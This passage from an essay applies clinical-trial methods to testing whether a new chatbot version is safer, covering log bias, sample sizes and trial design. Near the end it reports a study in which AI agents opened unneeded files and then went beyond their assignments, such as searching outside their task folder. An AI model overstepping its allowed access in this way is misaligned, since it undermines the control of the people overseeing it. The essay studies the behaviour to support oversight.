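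1. **A precisely defined treatment, identical in both groups.** The company can meet this condition if it recorded the exact model, system prompt, tools and filters behind each answer and can still run that combination. A product name is not enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with other components, any of which may change.
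2. **A recent study with the same eligibility rules.** The logs can be very recent, and the company can limit them to the same countries and account types. But people decide for themselves when to use a chatbot, and a new version may attract different users.
3. **The same methods of evaluation.** The company can run today's grader on last month's answers, whereas a doctor cannot re-examine last year's patients. It cannot go back and measure what users did after reading an answer if nobody recorded it.
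4. **Comparable characteristics.** The company can check language, topic and account type, but not intent.
5. **The same organization and investigators.** This is easy to meet but offers less protection than in medicine, because a chatbot company has little control over who arrives or why.
6. **No other reason to expect different results.** The company can rarely meet this condition. New tricks for evading safeguards, news events and the release itself are all reasons to expect a change.

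The company can fully meet the conditions about its own system and measurements, but not those about its users, whose unrecorded intentions are the most likely source of hidden bias.

### The size of a randomized check

A randomized check of a rare harm requires a great deal of traffic. Suppose a company wants to exclude a doubling of the harm rate, with 80% power and a one-sided 2.5% test, and the two versions are in fact equally safe. The number of harmful conversations needed with each version is about

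2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) / ln 2]² ≈ 33

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the power, and ln 2 is the margin on a logarithmic scale. If the harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, each version needs about 3.3 million conversations. Smaller margins require many more:

| Harm rate with the old version | To exclude a doubling | To exclude a 50% increase | To exclude a 20% increase |
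|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 330,000 | 960,000 | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.3 million | 9.6 million | 47 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 330 million | 960 million | 4.7 billion |

The table gives the number of conversations needed per version, assuming they are independent. A test in which a few heavy users account for many of the conversations would need more.

Drug companies have run trials with about this many events. One trial randomly assigned 11,679 asthma patients to an inhaled steroid, either alone or with the drug salmeterol, to test whether it could rule out a doubling in the risk of serious asthma-related events. Such events occurred in 34 patients on the combination and 33 on the steroid alone. The hazard ratio was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.66, which ruled out a doubling.

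*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims. If that level is two-sided, the required number of events per version rises from 33 to 56.

Most outside evaluators have no users to randomize, but a chatbot with 500 million conversations a week could supply 6.6 million conversations from about 1.3% of one week's traffic. For a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations, even this chatbot would have to split all its traffic between the two versions for about nine days, and half of its users would already have the new version by then.

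Even with an unlimited supply of trustworthy old conversations, the new version would need about 16 events. For the rarest harm in the table, that means about 160 million new conversations, compared with 660 million across both versions without old logs. This saving would require logs that are almost free of drift. Replay can supply the new version's answers without exposing any users to them, but it cannot show what users would do with those answers.

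Every event in this calculation is a real harm. A company can run a live test in which it expects 66 cases of bad medical advice if both versions already give such advice at the same rate, but it cannot wait for 66 successful attempts to build a weapon. For the most serious harms, it has to count warning signs, such as answers that contain dangerous instructions, and rely on replay and deliberate attacks before release.

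### A design for testing a new version

The medical experience suggests a design with five parts: a randomized concurrent group, a comparison fixed in advance, a cap on the weight of old logs, a tipping-point analysis and outside access to the records. The chatbot company from the opening example, for instance, wants to show that its new version gives at most 2 more harmful answers per 10,000 conversations than the old one. Last month, the old version gave 30 per 10,000 across 400,000 conversations, and the new version gave 18 per 10,000 across 100,000.

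Before the test, the company writes down the margin, the definition of harm, the grader, the length of the test and the old logs it may use. It also needs to choose outcomes that match the claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of AI-written medical summaries. A randomized trial may show that the summaries save doctors time without showing that they preserve the clinical meaning.

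A large developer could randomize only a small share of its traffic. This company is smaller, so it randomly assigns half of its users to each version for a month, which gives 250,000 conversations per version. The old version gives 27 harmful answers per 10,000 and the new one 28. The new version's apparent advantage of 12 per 10,000 has disappeared because risky users no longer choose which version they get. The 95% confidence interval runs from the new version being about 2 per 10,000 better to about 4 worse, so the company has not shown that the new version is safer.

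Adding last month's 400,000 conversations with the old version at full weight would reverse this result. The control rate would rise to 28.8, and the interval would run from 3.3 better to 1.6 worse, which is inside the margin. The claim would succeed only because last month's users were riskier than this month's.

The company can use Pocock's formula to set the cap. If past months show that the old version's harm rate typically drifts by 3 per 10,000, the 400,000 old conversations count as about 28,000 current ones, or 10% of the control estimate. At that weight, the interval runs from 2.1 better to 3.5 worse, and the claim still fails. Borrowing this little can't distort the result much, but it also narrows the interval by only about 2%.

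If the typical drift were only 0.5 per 10,000, the same logs would count as about 290,000 conversations and more than double the control group. A company can measure the drift by keeping an old version running for a small random group through several releases. Medical researchers may wait decades for a comparable series of trials, so AI developers could justify more borrowing than is usual in medicine once they have collected the randomized data.

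In the tipping-point analysis, a drift of about 0.6 per 10,000 in the old logs would have been enough to overturn the fully pooled result, and the randomized old-version group differed from those logs by 3. With the 10% cap and a margin of 5 instead of 2, the claim would have succeeded, and only a drift of about 15 could have overturned it. But the company fixed the margin at 2 and cannot change it after seeing the result. It can report the size of increase it has ruled out, or plan a longer test. For 80% power at a margin of 2, it would need about 1.1 million conversations per version, which is more than four months of its traffic.

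Outside reviewers need access to the assignment records, the graded answers and the logs that the company left out. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for the US government's assessment of AI models' hacking abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research centers as independent assessors, since they don't depend on money from AI developers. Separating the standard-setter from the assessor would help here too, because a company that sets its own margin and grades its own model could adjust either one to get the result it prefers.

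### Costs and ethics of the design

Splitting users at random may give some of them a worse model. At the upper end of the interval, the new version would have produced about 100 extra harmful answers during the month. Releasing it to everyone would have produced twice as many, so the test is less dangerous than releasing the new version untested, though more dangerous than not releasing it.

Patients in a drug trial normally give informed consent, but many chatbot users do not know they are in an experiment. Douglas and colleagues note that online experiments can be costly or unethical and can worsen people's experience. A company can tell users about its tests and let them opt out before assignment. This keeps the comparison fair, but the result applies only to users who stay in the test. Randomization is also hard to defend if the company already has good reason to think the new version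 is more harmful.

A stopping rule limits the damage from a very bad version. If the new version raised a harm from 1 to 10 per 100,000, about 33 cases would appear in its first 330,000 conversations, compared with about 3 for the old version. The company could then stop the test a tenth of the way through. It would have to set the rule in advance and correct for repeated looks at the data, because each look is another chance of a false alarm.

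The design also favors large companies. A startup with 10,000 conversations a month would need 55 years to collect 3.3 million for each of two versions. This supports the objection that strict testing rules protect incumbents, at least if every developer had to run its own test for rare harms. Startups that build on a larger company's model could rely partly on its results, but they would still have to test their own changes. Giving outsiders access to conversation logs would also require someone to remove or protect the private information in them.

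### Uses that need less evidence

Old logs are enough to show that a harm exists. If reviewers confirm that a chatbot encouraged a user to stop taking essential medicine, the chatbot can cause that harm, whatever led the user to choose that chatbot. Finding no cases is much weaker evidence that the harm doesn't occur. Finding none in 3 million conversations excludes only rates above about one in a million, and only for the kinds of conversation that the company logged and graded accurately.

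Logs can also help a company decide which problems to investigate first, because a wrong ranking would waste some researchers' time but wouldn't get a dangerous model certified. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) proposes following AI agents as epidemiologists follow groups of people. The study gave 200 agents, built on nine models, the same 18 tasks and recorded when an agent opened files it didn't need. Agents that had already opened such files during a task had 1.96 times the odds of later going beyond their assignment, for example by searching the system outside their task folder.

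The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.08 to 3.55, so even a weak unmeasured confounder could make the result nonsignificant. Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing the extra file access might avoid a quarter of the later violations, but only if the link is causal. A developer could easily test whether it is by randomly blocking some agents' access to unneeded files.

Jin and Syrgkanis's tests on article summaries also suggest that logs can help choose among models. Across 48 settings, a method that pooled the log with a small experiment had an average loss 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting, compared with 7.9% for the log alone and 8.8% for the experiment alone. However, the researchers simulated the users' choices, so they set the strength of the confounding themselves. Choosing a slightly worse summarizer is also a much smaller mistake than missing a doubling of serious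 harm.

Finally, a difference may be too large for any plausible bias to explain, as with sebelipase alfa and probably Waymo's overall injury rate. The 73% reduction in the earlier two-model example would not qualify, because the models were identical and a difference in user intent produced the reduction. But suppose the old version of a model gave a certain dangerous answer once in a million conversations, and the new version gives it once in a hundred on the day of its release. Unless the company finds a sudden surge in requests for that answer, it should withdraw the new version without waiting for a randomized test.
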